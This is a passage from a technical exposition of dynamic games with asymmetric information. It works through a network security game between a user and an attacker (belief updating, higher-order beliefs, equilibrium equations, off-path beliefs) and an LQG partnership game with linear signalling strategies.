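| 0.9 | "not secure" | 0.982 | 0.379 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | "secure" | 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.327 |
| 0.1 | "not secure" | 0.4 | 0.021 | 0.491 |

The first entry, for example, is the probability that an idle attacker on a secure network had a belief of 0.9 (0.9/0.95) multiplied by the probability that the new signal is correct (0.6). Both players can draw up this table, and so can an outsider who has seen only the two actions.

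The table for the user is shorter because her request revealed her first signal. If the network is secure, her belief that it is secure is now 0.993 with probability 0.9 and 0.633 with probability 0.1. If the network is insecure, these probabilities are swapped.

When the players use structured strategies, both updates need only the current beliefs, the prescriptions, the actions and the new signals. If the attacker's action depended on the order in which the signals arrived, for instance, the distribution of the attacker's belief wouldn't be enough to work out how likely the action was. The independence result holds whether or not the strategies are structured.

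### What the user believes about the attacker's belief

The user doesn't know which column of the attacker's table applies, but her private belief gives a probability for each. Write hU for everything she knows, her signals and the public history. The law of total probability gives

P(ξA | hU) = Σ P(ξA | v, hU) P(v | hU),

where the sum is over the two states. Given v, her signals say nothing about the attacker's, so the first factor is just πA(ξA | v). The second is her private belief. Therefore

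P(ξA | hU) = Σ πA(ξA | v) ξU(v).

In Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos's central result, the user's belief about the attacker's belief is the average of the public distributions for each state, weighted by her own probabilities for the states. In round 1, a user with a belief of 0.9 gives probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 to the attacker's belief being 0.9. A user with a belief of 0.1 gives it probability 0.18.

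| Attacker's belief | User's belief is 0.993 | User's belief is 0.633 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.992 | 0.565 | 0.387 |
| 0.982 | 0.377 | 0.280 |
| 0.6 | 0.034 | 0.140 |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 0.193 |

The two columns differ a lot, so the user's belief about the attacker's belief is still private. But it depends only on her belief about the network, so anyone who knew that her belief about the network was 0.633 could fill in the whole right-hand column.

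To choose an action, the user needs the joint distribution of the state and the attacker's belief, because she loses r₂ only if the network is insecure and the attacker strikes. The joint probability is ξU(v) πA(ξA | v). Suppose the attacker strikes in round 2 only if his belief is below 0.5. A user with a belief of 0.633 then expects an attack with probability 0.193, and an attack on an insecure network with probability 0.367 × 0.491 = 0.18. If she sends a request, her expected reward in that round is 0.633r₁ − 0.18r₂ − c. If she treated the state and the attack as independent, she would calculate 0.367 × 0.193 = 0.07 instead of 0.18 and underestimate the danger by more than half.

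### Beliefs of every higher order

The attacker also needs to predict the user, who acts partly on what she thinks the attacker believes. Her second-level belief is a publicly known function of her private belief, so an attacker who has probabilities for her private belief can derive probabilities for her second-level belief. This third level therefore requires no new private belief.

In round 1, an attacker with a belief of 0.1 assigns probability 0.82 to the user's belief also being 0.1. A user with that belief assigns probability 0.18 to the attacker's belief being 0.9. So the attacker thinks, with probability 0.82, that the user assigns probability 0.18 to the attacker's belief being 0.9. The user can repeat this calculation for each belief the attacker might have, which gives her the fourth level. Each new level is a public function of a player's private belief for the same reason as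 the one before, so neither player has to store more than ξ and π.

A user with belief ξ in round 1 expects the attacker's belief to be 0.18 + 0.64ξ on average, and the same formula holds with the roles reversed. If her belief is 0.9, she expects the attacker's to be 0.756. She expects the attacker to expect hers to be 0.664, and one level further the value is 0.605. Each of these values is 0.64 times as far from 0.5 as the one before it, so they approach 0.5, the probability from which both players started.

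Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos describe the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs as a chain that stops at the second step. In Harsanyi's terms, a player's type can now be her private belief about V, rather than her full list of signals or an infinite list of beliefs.

A player's belief about the facts doesn't always determine what she thinks other people believe. In an example from *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, people bet on a coin after some of them have traded data about it. The paper lists what has to be specified, including what player 1 believes player 2 believes. Player 1 thinks player 2's estimate is 0.65, because she knows exactly which part of her data she sold to player 2. That figure can't be worked out from her own estimate of the coin's bias, so one number per player is not enough. In the network game, one number per player is enough only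 because the public belief provides the rest of the information needed.

Babichenko (2026), in *Forecasting and Manipulating the Forecasts of Others*, derives higher-order beliefs similarly in games where the state keeps changing. In the paper's poker example, Babichenko tracks each player's belief about the order of the shuffled cards and how that belief depends on the true order, rather than tracking what each player thinks of the others' hands, what she thinks they think of hers, and so on. Beliefs about beliefs follow from combining these dependencies, just as the attacker's third-level belief follows from πU and πA.

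### Splitting the odds

The update of the private belief is simpler in odds, the probability of "secure" divided by the probability of "not secure". The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for both states, so it cancels:

new odds = old odds × αA(secure)/αA(not secure) × Q(x | secure, a)/Q(x | not secure, a).

Everyone can calculate the middle factor, because it depends only on the public belief, the prescription and the attacker's action. The last factor is the user's private evidence. After a request, the signal "secure" multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and "not secure" multiplies them by 1/9. After idling, the factors are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 1/1.5, respectively.

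If we apply the formula over several rounds, we can group the public factors into one product and the private factors into another. In the example, the attacker's idling multiplied the user's odds by 0.95/0.55 = 1.73, and her two "secure" signals multiplied them by 9 × 9 = 81. She started with odds of 1, so she ended with odds of about 140, which correspond to the earlier belief of 0.993.

*From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) finds the same split in a model where each person receives one private signal and then watches her neighbours' actions. Her log-odds are the sum of a term for her own signal and a term that one can calculate from the actions without knowing her signal.

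As with a person acting alone, a player's belief depends on the number of "secure" signals she has seen, not their order, but signals from accurate and inaccurate probes now count separately. For example, five signals of each accuracy can lead to 6 × 6 = 36 beliefs. The other player knows how many of her probes were accurate, because her actions are public.

Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, divide the odds differently. Their first factor is what an outsider could infer from all the actions a person has seen, including her own, and their second is what her signals add. For example, an attacker in round 2 with two "secure" signals has a belief of 0.992, which means odds of 121.5. In the first division, the public factor is 9, from the user's request, and the attacker's own signals contribute 9 × 1.5 = 13.5. In the second, an outsider also learns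 from the attacker's idling and has odds of 9 × 1.73 = 15.5. The attacker's signals then add a factor of only 7.8, because the idling had already revealed part of the information in the first signal. This 7.8 is also the ratio of the two probabilities in the first row of the attacker's table, 0.568 and 0.073.

Huang and colleagues use their division to derive an upper limit on how fast people can learn from one another when their payoffs depend only on the state and their own actions. If the public evidence became much stronger than private signals, people would ignore their signals, and their actions would stop adding to the public evidence. When each signal is wrong with probability 0.1, a network of 1,000 people learns at most ten times as fast as one person alone.

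### Noise that both signals share

All of this depends on the players' errors being independent given the state. Suppose instead that in round 1 both probes pass through the same gateway, which returns one reading to both players, and that this reading is wrong with probability 0.1. Both players then send requests whatever they saw, so their actions reveal nothing. In round 2, each gets a separate signal that is wrong with probability 0.1.

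Each player still has two signals that err with probability 0.1, and she works out her private belief as before. A user who saw "secure" and then "not secure" has a belief of 0.5, and so does one who saw them in the opposite order. These two users would also have the same belief about the attacker's belief if all errors were independent, but the shared reading makes their beliefs about it differ.

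| Attacker's belief | Independent errors, either order | Shared first reading, "secure" came first | Shared first reading, "not secure" came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.988 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.012 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.5 |

A user who saw "secure" first knows that the attacker saw it too, so the attacker has either two "secure" signals or one of each. If the user saw "not secure" first, the attacker has either one of each or two "not secure" signals. Suppose the attacker attacks only if their belief is below 0.1. The user who saw "secure" first then expects no attack, while the other expects one with probability 0.5, even though they have the same private belief and the same public history. A strategy that uses only ξ and π would have to treat both users the same way.

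When the two players share their first reading, the derivation of the central result fails where it replaces P(ξA | v, hU) with πA(ξA | v). Given only that the network is secure, the attacker's first signal was "secure" with probability 0.9. Given the user's own first signal as well, that probability is 1 or 0. The independence proof fails for the same reason. It puts Q(x₁ | v) in one bracket and Q(y₁ | v) in the other, but the joint probability of a shared reading can't be factored this way.

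The same problem arises when the error is only partly shared. Suppose the gateway returns one reading to both players half the time and two independent readings otherwise. A user who saw "secure" and then "not secure" believes with probability 0.75 that the attacker's first signal was "secure". If she saw them in the opposite order, the probability is 0.25. The attacker couldn't work out this number even from the user's private belief, so the attacker has to form a belief about it, the user has to form a belief about that belief, and so on.

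Engineers face a similar difficulty in sensor networks, where each sensor has to compress its data before sending it to be combined with the others' data. *On Quantizer Design for Distributed Bayesian Estimation in Sensor Networks* (2014) handles observations that are dependent even given the quantity of interest by introducing an extra hidden variable, chosen so that the observations are independent given that variable. *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints* (2013) shows that if the observations are independent given the quantity of interest, summaries that preserve each sensor's information about that quantity are also good enough when combined. If the observations are dependent, such summaries may not be good enough, but summaries that preserve each sensor's information about the extra variable are.

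In the network game, the extra variable is whether the gateway's reading was wrong. The players' signals are independent given this variable and the state, so the proof works with the two together in place of V. Private beliefs now cover four combinations of state and reading, and the two users' beliefs differ. The user who saw "secure" initially assigns probability 0.5 to a secure network with a correct reading and 0.5 to an insecure network with a wrong reading. The other user initially assigns 0.5 to a secure network with a wrong reading and 0.5 to an insecure network with a correct reading.

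*Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints* notes that every model of this kind has a version with such a variable, but that the approach is useful only if the variable is well chosen. The complete list of both players' signals, for example, restores independence but compresses nothing. A gateway that is either faulty or sound for the whole game adds just one unknown. If it instead makes a new shared error in every round, the players need beliefs about all the past errors, because those errors shaped what the other player believes now. The summary then grows with the history it was meant to replace, reaching 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 combinations after ten rounds.

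A hidden state that changes at random can cause the same growth, since each change affects every player's later signals. In the games Babichenko studies, the players keep an estimate of every random shock since the start, so they have more to remember as the game goes on.

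## Two users of a network: the equilibrium equation

The rules for updating beliefs in the network game work for any prescriptions, including ones that no sensible player would follow. In an equilibrium, each player must also want to follow her own. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos turn this requirement into an equation much like the one for the public-good game. For every public belief π and every private belief ξ that the user might hold, her prescription has to satisfy

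γU*(· | ξ) maximises E[ RU(V, a) + WU(F(π, γ*, a), G(ξ, π, γA*, a, x)) ].

RU is her reward in this round. F updates the public belief, and G updates her private belief. WU is again her expected total reward from the next round on, and it is zero after the last round. The attacker's prescription must satisfy the same equation with the roles reversed, and both equations must hold at the same time.

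In the expectation, the attacker follows γA*, while the user takes the action she is considering. Her next signal x depends on the state and her own action. Unlike Ann's cost, the user's private belief changes every round and affects what she expects the attacker to believe.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos prove that any solution of these equations, together with the beliefs it generates, is a structured PBE. Conversely, every structured PBE of this form solves the equations.

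### One player's decision problem

The proof looks at one player at a time. Suppose the attacker follows γA* and everybody updates the public belief with γ*. The user then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of one person deciding repeatedly under uncertainty. In each round the process is in some state, and her action determines her expected reward and the probabilities of the next state. Earlier states and actions must not matter once the current state is known. (This "state" is a technical term and has nothing to do with whether the network is secure.)

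Here the state is the pair (π, ξU). To see that it is enough, consider the probability that the network is in state v, the attacker believes ξA and takes action aA, and the user's next signal is x:

ξU(v) × πA(ξA | v) × γA*(aA | ξA) × Q(x | v, a).

Her older signals and the earlier actions affect this product only through ξU and π. Each combination leads to one new public belief and one new private belief, so adding up the combinations' probabilities gives the probabilities of the next state. The same product without its last factor gives her expected reward.

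Take the earlier example, in which a user with a belief of 0.9 sends a request, one with 0.1 stays idle, and only an attacker with a belief of 0.1 attacks, with probability 0.5. A user with a belief of 0.9 faces these possibilities:

| Attacker's action and her next signal | Probability if she requests | New belief | Probability if she idles | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, "secure" | 0.775 | 0.993 | 0.535 | 0.959 |
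| Idle, "not secure" | 0.135 | 0.633 | 0.375 | 0.912 |
| Attack, "secure" | 0.045 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.6 |
| Attack, "not secure" | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.4 |

By a standard result, someone facing such a process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, even when she can use her whole record. So the user has a best reply that depends only on π and ξU, and backward induction finds it.

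*Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* applies a similar equation to players who each get one private signal before play starts. The signals may be correlated in any way, so the method would cover even a single reading that both players share. The public belief is a joint distribution over everyone's signals, and each player conditions it on her own. The paper contains a conjecture that this can't work if the private information keeps changing, because that would create an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, and it leaves open whether some special structure would help. One structure that does help is a fixed V with fresh signals that are independent given V.

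### Why a fixed point remains

The decision process is defined only once we fix how people interpret actions. In the example above, a request reveals the signal "secure" and idling reveals "not secure". Suppose a user with a belief of 0.9 secretly departs from this rule and stays idle. The attacker still reads idling as "not secure" and divides the odds of a secure network by 9, so an attacker's belief of 0.9 falls to 0.5 before the next signal arrives.

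The user knows that the attacker has drawn the wrong conclusion. She still has to update the public belief in the same way, because she needs it to predict what the attacker will do. Her private belief remains correct, since her own prescription doesn't appear in G. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos use this to show that the beliefs the rules assign to a player always match her actual beliefs, even after she deviates. The pair (π, ξU) records both what she knows and what others think she knows.

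As in the public-good game, the prescriptions must be best replies when everyone uses those same prescriptions to interpret actions. This must hold for both players at once, so solving one player's decision process isn't enough.

### One round by hand

With one round left, W is zero and neither player cares what an action reveals. Suppose the gains and losses r₁ and r₂ are both 1, the cost c is 0.05, the players start from a probability of 0.5, and their signals are wrong with probability 0.1.

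A user who saw "secure" gets at least 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75 from a request, even if an insecure network is certain to be attacked, so she always sends one. An attacker who saw "secure" gets at most 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = −0.85 from an attack, and so never attacks.

That leaves the players who saw "not secure". Let p be the probability that such a user sends a request and q the probability that such an attacker attacks. On an insecure network, the user is active with probability 0.1 + 0.9p, and the attacker attacks with probability 0.9q. With beliefs of 0.1, their expected rewards from acting are

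user: 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.9q − 0.05 = 0.05 − 0.81q,

attacker: 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9p) − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.81p − 0.06.

Staying idle gives zero. Both players are indifferent if q = 0.05/0.81 = 5/81, about 0.06, and p = 0.06/0.81 = 2/27, about 0.07.

There is no equilibrium without randomisation. If the user never sends a request after "not secure", the attacker would lose 0.06 on average by attacking and so stays idle, but then the user would gain 0.05 by sending one. If she always sends one, the attacker gains 0.75 by attacking and so attacks, and she loses 0.76. The solution is unique because the same reasoning rules out every value of p except 2/27. Below 2/27 the attacker never attacks and the user should always send a request, and above it the attacker always attacks and she never should.

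An ordinary decision process does not require randomising, because some single action is always best. Here the user has two best actions, and any mixture of them is equally good for her. Only the mixture 2/27 also keeps the attacker indifferent, a requirement that the fixed point adds to the user's own optimisation.

For any cost c between 0 and 0.1, the same calculation gives p = (0.01 + c)/0.81 and q = (0.1 − c)/0.81. A higher cost makes the user request *more* often after seeing "not secure", because the attacker also incurs the cost and needs a more promising target to be willing to attack. Above 0.1, a user who saw "not secure" expects to gain less than the cost of a request even if nobody attacks. She then requests only after "secure", the attacker never attacks, and there is an equilibrium without randomisation.

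### An attack that nobody expected

Now let the cost be 0.15 and the game last two rounds. In one equilibrium, round 1 goes as just described, with a request only after "secure" and no attacks. What should the user believe if she sees an attack anyway?

The attack had probability zero in both states, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos treat the attacker as having picked an action at random, with equal probabilities and regardless of private information. The attack then has probability 1/2 whether or not the network is secure, this factor cancels, and the user learns nothing from it. Their reason is that she doesn't know what strategy a deviator is following. The new signals still count, and the public belief follows the same rule, so everyone continues to agree on it. (In a 2020 version of the paper, they let beliefs after such events be arbitrary.)

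The rule applies only if an action was impossible for every belief the player might have held. In the one-round game with a cost of 0.05, an attacker who saw "secure" is never supposed to attack. If he did, nobody would notice the deviation, because everyone would conclude by Bayes' rule that he had seen "not secure".

Bayes' rule also allows other interpretations of the unexpected attack: the user could take it as proof that the attacker saw "not secure", or as proof that the attacker saw "secure". The table shows how each interpretation affects a user who saw "secure", sent a request, and then got the signal "not secure". The last column gives an attacker's expected reward over both rounds if it saw "not secure" and attacks in round 1, compared with 0.0045 if it stays idle in that round.

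| What the user infers from the attack | User's belief in round 2 | Attacker's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | −0.16 |
| The attacker saw "not secure" | 0.1 | −0.16 |
| The attacker saw "secure" | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Under all three readings, attacking in round 1 lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 0.16, because the user is probably idle. Under the third, a user who had seen "not secure" responds to the attack by thinking that the attacker saw the opposite, so her belief rises from 0.1 to 0.5. A second signal of "secure" raises it to 0.6, which is enough for her to send a request in round 2, where the attacker is waiting. The attacker expects to earn 0.25 in that round, more than the 0.16 lost in round 1. The strategies therefore form an equilibrium under the first two readings but not under the third.

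The third reading seems perverse, since an attacker who saw "secure" has the least reason to attack. But most definitions of PBE allow it.

### What the definitions require

The weakest definition, weak PBE, applies Bayes' rule only to events that the strategies make possible. After the unexpected attack, the user could therefore be certain that the network is insecure, although the attacker, with only one unreliable signal, couldn't have known this.

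Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave the standard remedy for games in which everyone sees all actions and the players' private information is independent. As Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, summarises it, they impose three conditions:

- What people learn about a player in a round depends only on her own action in that round, along with the earlier public history.
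- They apply Bayes' rule from each round to the next wherever it works, even after an earlier surprise.
- Their beliefs about different players remain independent.

The network game falls outside this class because its signals are dependent, though Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos argue that their rule respects the same constraints. If we apply the idea separately for each state of the network, the other user can learn from an unexpected attack at most what the attacker had seen. A single signal multiplies the odds by a factor between 1/9 and 9. A user's belief of 0.9 may therefore change to anything from 0.5 to 0.988 before her next signal, but she can't become certain that the network is insecure. All three readings in the table stay within this limit.

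Watson proposes a condition for general games called plain consistency. Suppose a player is uncertain about two things, regards them as independent, and then learns something about each. Even if what she learned about one had probability zero, she must still apply Bayes' rule to the other and continue to treat the two as independent.

Watson shows in a small example how much this can matter. A state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who doesn't know the state chooses a test of it. A receiver sees the test and its result, then picks an action. Action 0 gives her nothing, while action 1 gives her 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender wants action 1 in either state. The sender's best test reports 1 every time in state 1 and half the time in state 0. After a report of 1, the receiver believes the state is 1 with probability 2/3, which is just enough for her to choose action 1, so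 the sender gets action 1 with probability 0.75.

There is a weak PBE in which the sender chooses a perfectly accurate test and succeeds only half the time. The sender doesn't switch because the receiver would take any other choice of test as proof that the state is 0. This belief makes no sense, and plain consistency rules it out, because the sender hasn't seen the state and so can't reveal anything about it through the choice of test.

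Sequential equilibrium is stricter. In its definition, players make mistakes independently at each information set, so every action has at least a tiny probability and Bayes' rule always applies. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of the beliefs given by Bayes' rule as the mistakes become rarer. According to Konicki and colleagues, this is hard to verify, and their algorithm uses Bonanno's weaker condition instead. That condition requires a ranking of all points in the game by plausibility, such that players always believe they are at one of the most plausible points consistent with what they have seen.

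Even sequential equilibrium doesn't determine how the user should read the unexpected attack. If attackers make mistakes equally often whatever they saw, the user learns nothing from the attack, as in Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos's rule. If those who saw "secure" attack by mistake with probability ε and those who saw "not secure" do so with probability ε², then nearly all attacks come from the first group as ε shrinks, which gives the third reading. Excluding that reading requires considering who could have gained from the deviation, as in refinements like the intuitive criterion.

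Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, question the assumption that mistakes are independent. In their example, three firms decide whether to invest, and a firm that invests earns the number of investing firms minus 1.5. Firms A and B choose simultaneously, and C sees only B's choice. In equilibrium all three invest. If B unexpectedly doesn't invest, sequential equilibrium requires C to keep believing that A did, so C invests. Merotto and Wolitzky's definition also allows C to suspect a shock that hit both A and B, and to stay out. In this example, the choice of definition affects only C's response to a surprise.

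Correlated mistakes would do more harm in the network game. If the user could suspect that whatever caused the attack also affected her own probe, the players' signals would no longer be independent given V, and the public belief would have to include more information. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos treat a deviator as acting at random, which determines what players believe after a deviation and also limits what the public belief must include.

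### Whether the equation has a solution

The theorem describes what follows from a solution but doesn't guarantee that one exists. A solution always exists in the last round, because W is zero and the players have finitely many possible beliefs, so Nash's theorem on finite games applies. The usual proof doesn't work for earlier rounds because it requires payoffs to change continuously with the strategies, and *Sequential decomposition of repeated games with asymmetric information and dependent states* identifies two reasons why they may not.

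One is Bayes' rule itself. In the two-round game, suppose that attackers who saw "not secure" attack in round 1 with a tiny probability ε and the others never do. An attack then proves that the attacker saw "not secure", however small ε is, and the user in the table has a belief of 0.1. At ε = 0 the special rule applies instead, and her belief jumps to 0.5. No other rule would remove all such jumps, because if both kinds of attacker attack with tiny probabilities, the inference depends on the ratio of those probabilities, which can approach any value as they go to zero.

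W can also jump, because behaviour in the next round can jump. In the public-good game, if the probability πB that Bob has a high cost is above 0.2, a low-cost Bob switches from never contributing to always contributing as πA rises past 0.2. A small change in what Ann's action reveals in round 1 can then have a large effect on her payoff in round 2.

*Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (Vasal, 2020) reports a proof that equations of this kind have solutions. A later counterexample, in which the players' private information is independent, conflicts with that result. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos regard the general question as open and find the examples they solved numerically somewhat encouraging.

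An equilibrium may also exist when the full set of equations has no solution. Vasal and colleagues note that, with independent private information, a structured PBE has to satisfy the equation only at public beliefs that some sequence of actions leads to. The network game has at most four such beliefs in round 2 and sixteen in round 3. But these beliefs depend on the prescriptions in earlier rounds, which a backward calculation hasn't yet determined.

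## Two partners with Gaussian signals: linear strategies and signalling

In the network game, a public belief is a table with a row for every private belief a player might hold, and a backward calculation has to solve the equilibrium equation for every possible table. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos also study an LQG game, with linear signals, quadratic payoffs and Gaussian uncertainty, in which a few numbers replace each table. A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is completely described by its mean and variance.

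Engineers have long used LQG models for problems with a single decision-maker. She estimates the hidden state with the Kalman filter, which corrects her estimate by a known fraction of the difference between each observation and what she predicted. Her best action is a linear function of the estimate, and she can calculate before observing anything how accurate the estimate will be. It isn't obvious that any of this holds with several players.

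### A project with an unknown attribute

In the main example, two partners, here called Carol and Dave, work on a project with an unknown attribute v. Its initial distribution has mean 0 and variance 1. In each round, each partner receives a private signal, equal to v plus Gaussian noise, and chooses an effort, which can be any number. Both then see both efforts. Carol's reward in the round is

a_C v + a_C a_D/2 − a_C²,

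and Dave's is the same with the roles reversed. The first term rewards effort that matches the attribute (if v is negative, effort should be too), the second rewards working in the same direction as the partner, and the third is the cost. Unlike in the network game, the accuracy of the signals doesn't depend on what the players do.

Suppose first that both partners know v. Carol's reward is highest when v + a_D/2 − 2a_C = 0, so she chooses a_C = v/2 + a_D/4. Dave follows the same rule, and solving the two equations gives an effort of 2v/3 each. If v is 3, both choose 2 and earn 4. Their efforts don't affect later beliefs, so they choose these efforts in every round.

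### Why beliefs stay Gaussian

Now suppose that every signal has noise of variance 1. After one signal x, Carol attributes half of it to v and half to noise, so her estimate of v is x/2. After n signals, her estimate is their sum divided by n + 1, and the variance of her belief is 1/(n + 1). Since the variance depends only on the number of signals, Dave can calculate it, and only Carol's estimate is private.

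A strategy is linear if the player's effort is Lv̂ + m, where v̂ is her own estimate and both partners know the slope L and the term m. As long as L isn't zero, Dave can subtract m from Carol's effort and divide by L to recover her estimate, and from it her signal. He then uses her signal as if it were his own, and his belief is still Gaussian. The same argument applies in the next round.

This wouldn't work for every strategy. If Carol worked at a fixed pace whenever her estimate was positive and otherwise did nothing, Dave would learn only the sign of her estimate. His belief would become lopsided, so a mean and a variance would no longer describe it.

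Linear strategies also remove the problem of unexpected actions. Gaussian signals can take any value, so every effort is one Carol might have chosen after some signal. Bayes' rule always applies, so the model needs no special rule for deviations.

### Estimating a partner's estimate

At the start of round 2, the partners know both first signals, and each has a new private one. If S is the sum of the first signals and y is Dave's new signal, his estimate of v is (S + y)/4. Carol doesn't know y, so her best guess for it is her own estimate of v, v̂_C, because the error in Dave's signal is independent of everything she has seen. Her estimate of his estimate is therefore v̂_C/4 + S/4.

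Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Linear Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, proved that this relation is linear whenever the strategies are. Given v and the past actions, Dave's estimate is on average Ev + f, where E and f are public. (E is a number, or a matrix if v has several components, not an expectation.) Carol doesn't know v, so she substitutes her own estimate and expects Dave's to be Ev̂_C + f. This is the LQG version of the result for the network game, where the user averaged the attacker's public distributions, weighted by her own probabilities for the states. Higher-order estimates follow in the same way. For instance, if E and f are the same for both partners, Carol expects Dave's estimate of hers to be E(Ev̂_C + f) + f.

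In round t, 2(t − 1) signals are already public, and each partner has one new private signal. Each partner's estimate is the sum of the 2t − 1 signals they have seen, divided by 2t. This gives E = 1/(2t) and f = S/(2t), where S is now the sum of all the public signals. As more signals become public, each partner's private estimate becomes less informative about the other's, and E approaches zero.

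The partners can calculate E before the game starts, but f depends on what they do. Suppose Carol's first signal is 1 and Dave's is 2. Once their efforts have revealed both signals, f is 3/4. If Carol's next signal is 0.6, her estimate of v is (1 + 2 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9, and her estimate of Dave's estimate is 0.9/4 + 0.75 = 0.975. If Dave's first signal had been −2, his effort would have been different and f would be −1/4.

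### The last round

In the last round nobody has a reason to influence later beliefs, so Carol's best effort is half her estimate of v plus a quarter of the effort she expects from Dave. If Dave uses Lv̂_D + m, this is

v̂_C/2 + [L(Ev̂_C + f) + m]/4.

In an equilibrium where both partners use the same L and m, this must equal Lv̂_C + m for every v̂_C. The slopes match if L = 1/2 + LE/4, which gives L = 2/(4 − E). The constants match if m = (Lf + m)/4, which gives m = Lf/3.

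With E = 1/4 in round 2, the slope is 8/15, which matches the 0.5333 that Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos found numerically. In the example above, Carol's effort is 0.533 × 0.9 + 0.178 × 0.75 = 0.61.

If the game had only one round, E would be 1/2 and f would be 0, so the slope would be 4/7, or about 0.571. This is less than the 2/3 under full information because Carol expects Dave's estimate to be closer to zero than hers, so she expects less help from him.

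### Signalling in the first round

The reported slope for the first of two rounds is 0.6722, well above the 0.571 for a one-round game. The partners have the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from the second round that follows.

If Carol works a little harder in round 1, Dave infers that her signal was higher and works harder in round 2, which benefits her because her reward includes the product of their efforts. We can calculate this benefit in three steps.

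- Carol's effort is Lx/2 when her signal is x, so one extra unit of effort raises the signal that Dave infers by 2/L.
- Each unit of inferred signal adds 1/4 to Dave's estimate and 1/4 to f. His effort in round 2 rises by (8/15)(1/4 + 1/12) = 8/45, and so by 16/(45L) for each extra unit of Carol's effort.
- Carol gains half of her own effort in round 2 times the increase in Dave's. Given her first estimate v̂, she expects her effort in round 2 to be 2v̂/3, so the gain is 16v̂/(135L).

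(She may also adjust her own effort in round 2, but since it was already optimal, a small adjustment has almost no effect on her reward.)

Suppose both partners use the same slope L in round 1. Carol's effort a is then optimal if the total effect of a small change is zero:

v̂ + Lv̂/4 − 2a + 16v̂/(135L) = 0.

In equilibrium a must equal Lv̂. Substituting this and multiplying by L/v̂ gives

(7/4)L² − L − 16/135 = 0,

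and the positive solution is L = 0.6722, as reported.

In this equilibrium, Dave knows the slope and infers Carol's signal correctly. But if she went back to a slope of 4/7, he would think her signal was worse than it was, and she would lose more in round 2 than she saved in round 1.

The direction of the effect depends on the payoffs. In the public-good game, low-cost players contributed less to look like high-cost ones. If the partners in the project were rivals, each would similarly hold back in the first round so that the other would hold back later. Replacing +a_C a_D/2 with −a_C a_D/2 in both rewards gives a slope of 0.44 in a one-round game and 0.40 in the first of two rounds.

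### Other linear equilibria

The quadratic equation also has a negative solution, L = −0.1008. For both solutions, Carol's expected total reward is a downward-opening parabola in her own effort, so the effort that solves the equation maximizes it. Both solutions are therefore equilibria.

The quadratic equation assumes that the partners have the same slope. If their slopes can differ, Carol's condition becomes

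1 + L_D/4 − 2L_C + 16/(135L_C) = 0,

and Dave's is the same with the roles reversed. These two equations have two further solutions, in which one partner has a slope of 0.589 and the other −0.089. Each partner's reward again curves downwards in her own effort, so the game has at least four linear equilibria.

In the equilibrium where both slopes are negative, a partner with good news puts in slightly negative effort, and the other partner reads low effort as good news. Carol would gain in round 1 by working harder. But the slope is so close to zero that one extra unit of effort would lower the signal Dave infers by about 20. At the equilibrium effort, the resulting loss in round 2 exactly cancels the gain in round 1.

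All four equilibria reveal the first signals completely, so play in round 2 is the same in each. The partners expect to earn 0.64 between them in that round. In round 1 they expect to earn 0.333 if both slopes are positive and 0.059 if the slopes differ, and to lose 0.108 if both are negative. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos note that they found only one of the possible equilibria and that others might give higher rewards. The other three here give lower rewards, and a search by repeated best replies is unlikely to find them. For example, if both partners start from a slope of −0.1 and keep switching to the best reply, the slope moves to −0.124, then to 0.146, and eventually to 0.672.

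### The backward and forward algorithms

The hand calculation solved the last round first and then used the solution in round 1. The general algorithm does the same, with matrices in place of numbers.

Linear strategies work because expected future rewards are always quadratic. In the last round, Carol's expected reward is the square of her effort, L²(v̂ + f/3)². In the round before, the next values of v̂ and f are linear functions of the current efforts and the new signals. Her expected total reward is therefore quadratic in her current effort, and the effort that maximises it is linear in the current v̂ and f. This holds even when she can choose any strategy, so a partner facing a linear strategy gains nothing from a more complicated one.

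The backward algorithm starts in the last round with future rewards of zero. For every possible value of E and of the covariances (the variances of the beliefs and how their components vary together), it solves for the slopes, the weights that turn f into m, and the coefficients of the quadratic future reward. It then moves back a round and repeats.

As in the public-good game, the forward algorithm then looks up the solutions for the actual beliefs. It calculates E and the covariances in round 1 from the initial variance and the noise, then uses each round's slopes to calculate the next round's values. Both algorithms can finish before play begins, so during the game the partners only have to update their own estimates and f.

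The slopes matter for the forward step when v has several components, but hardly matter in the project, where any nonzero slope reveals the whole signal. In another example, v is a pair of attributes (v₁, v₂), each with variance 1. Carol's reward is a_C v₁ + a_C a_D − a_C², while Dave's contains v₂ instead of v₁. Under full information Carol's effort is 2v₁/3 + v₂/3, where v₂ matters to her only because it affects Dave's effort. When each partner observes both attributes with noise of variance 1, her slopes are 0.722 and 0.240 in the first of two rounds and 0.486 and 0.084 in the second. In a one-round game they would be 0.533 and 0.133.

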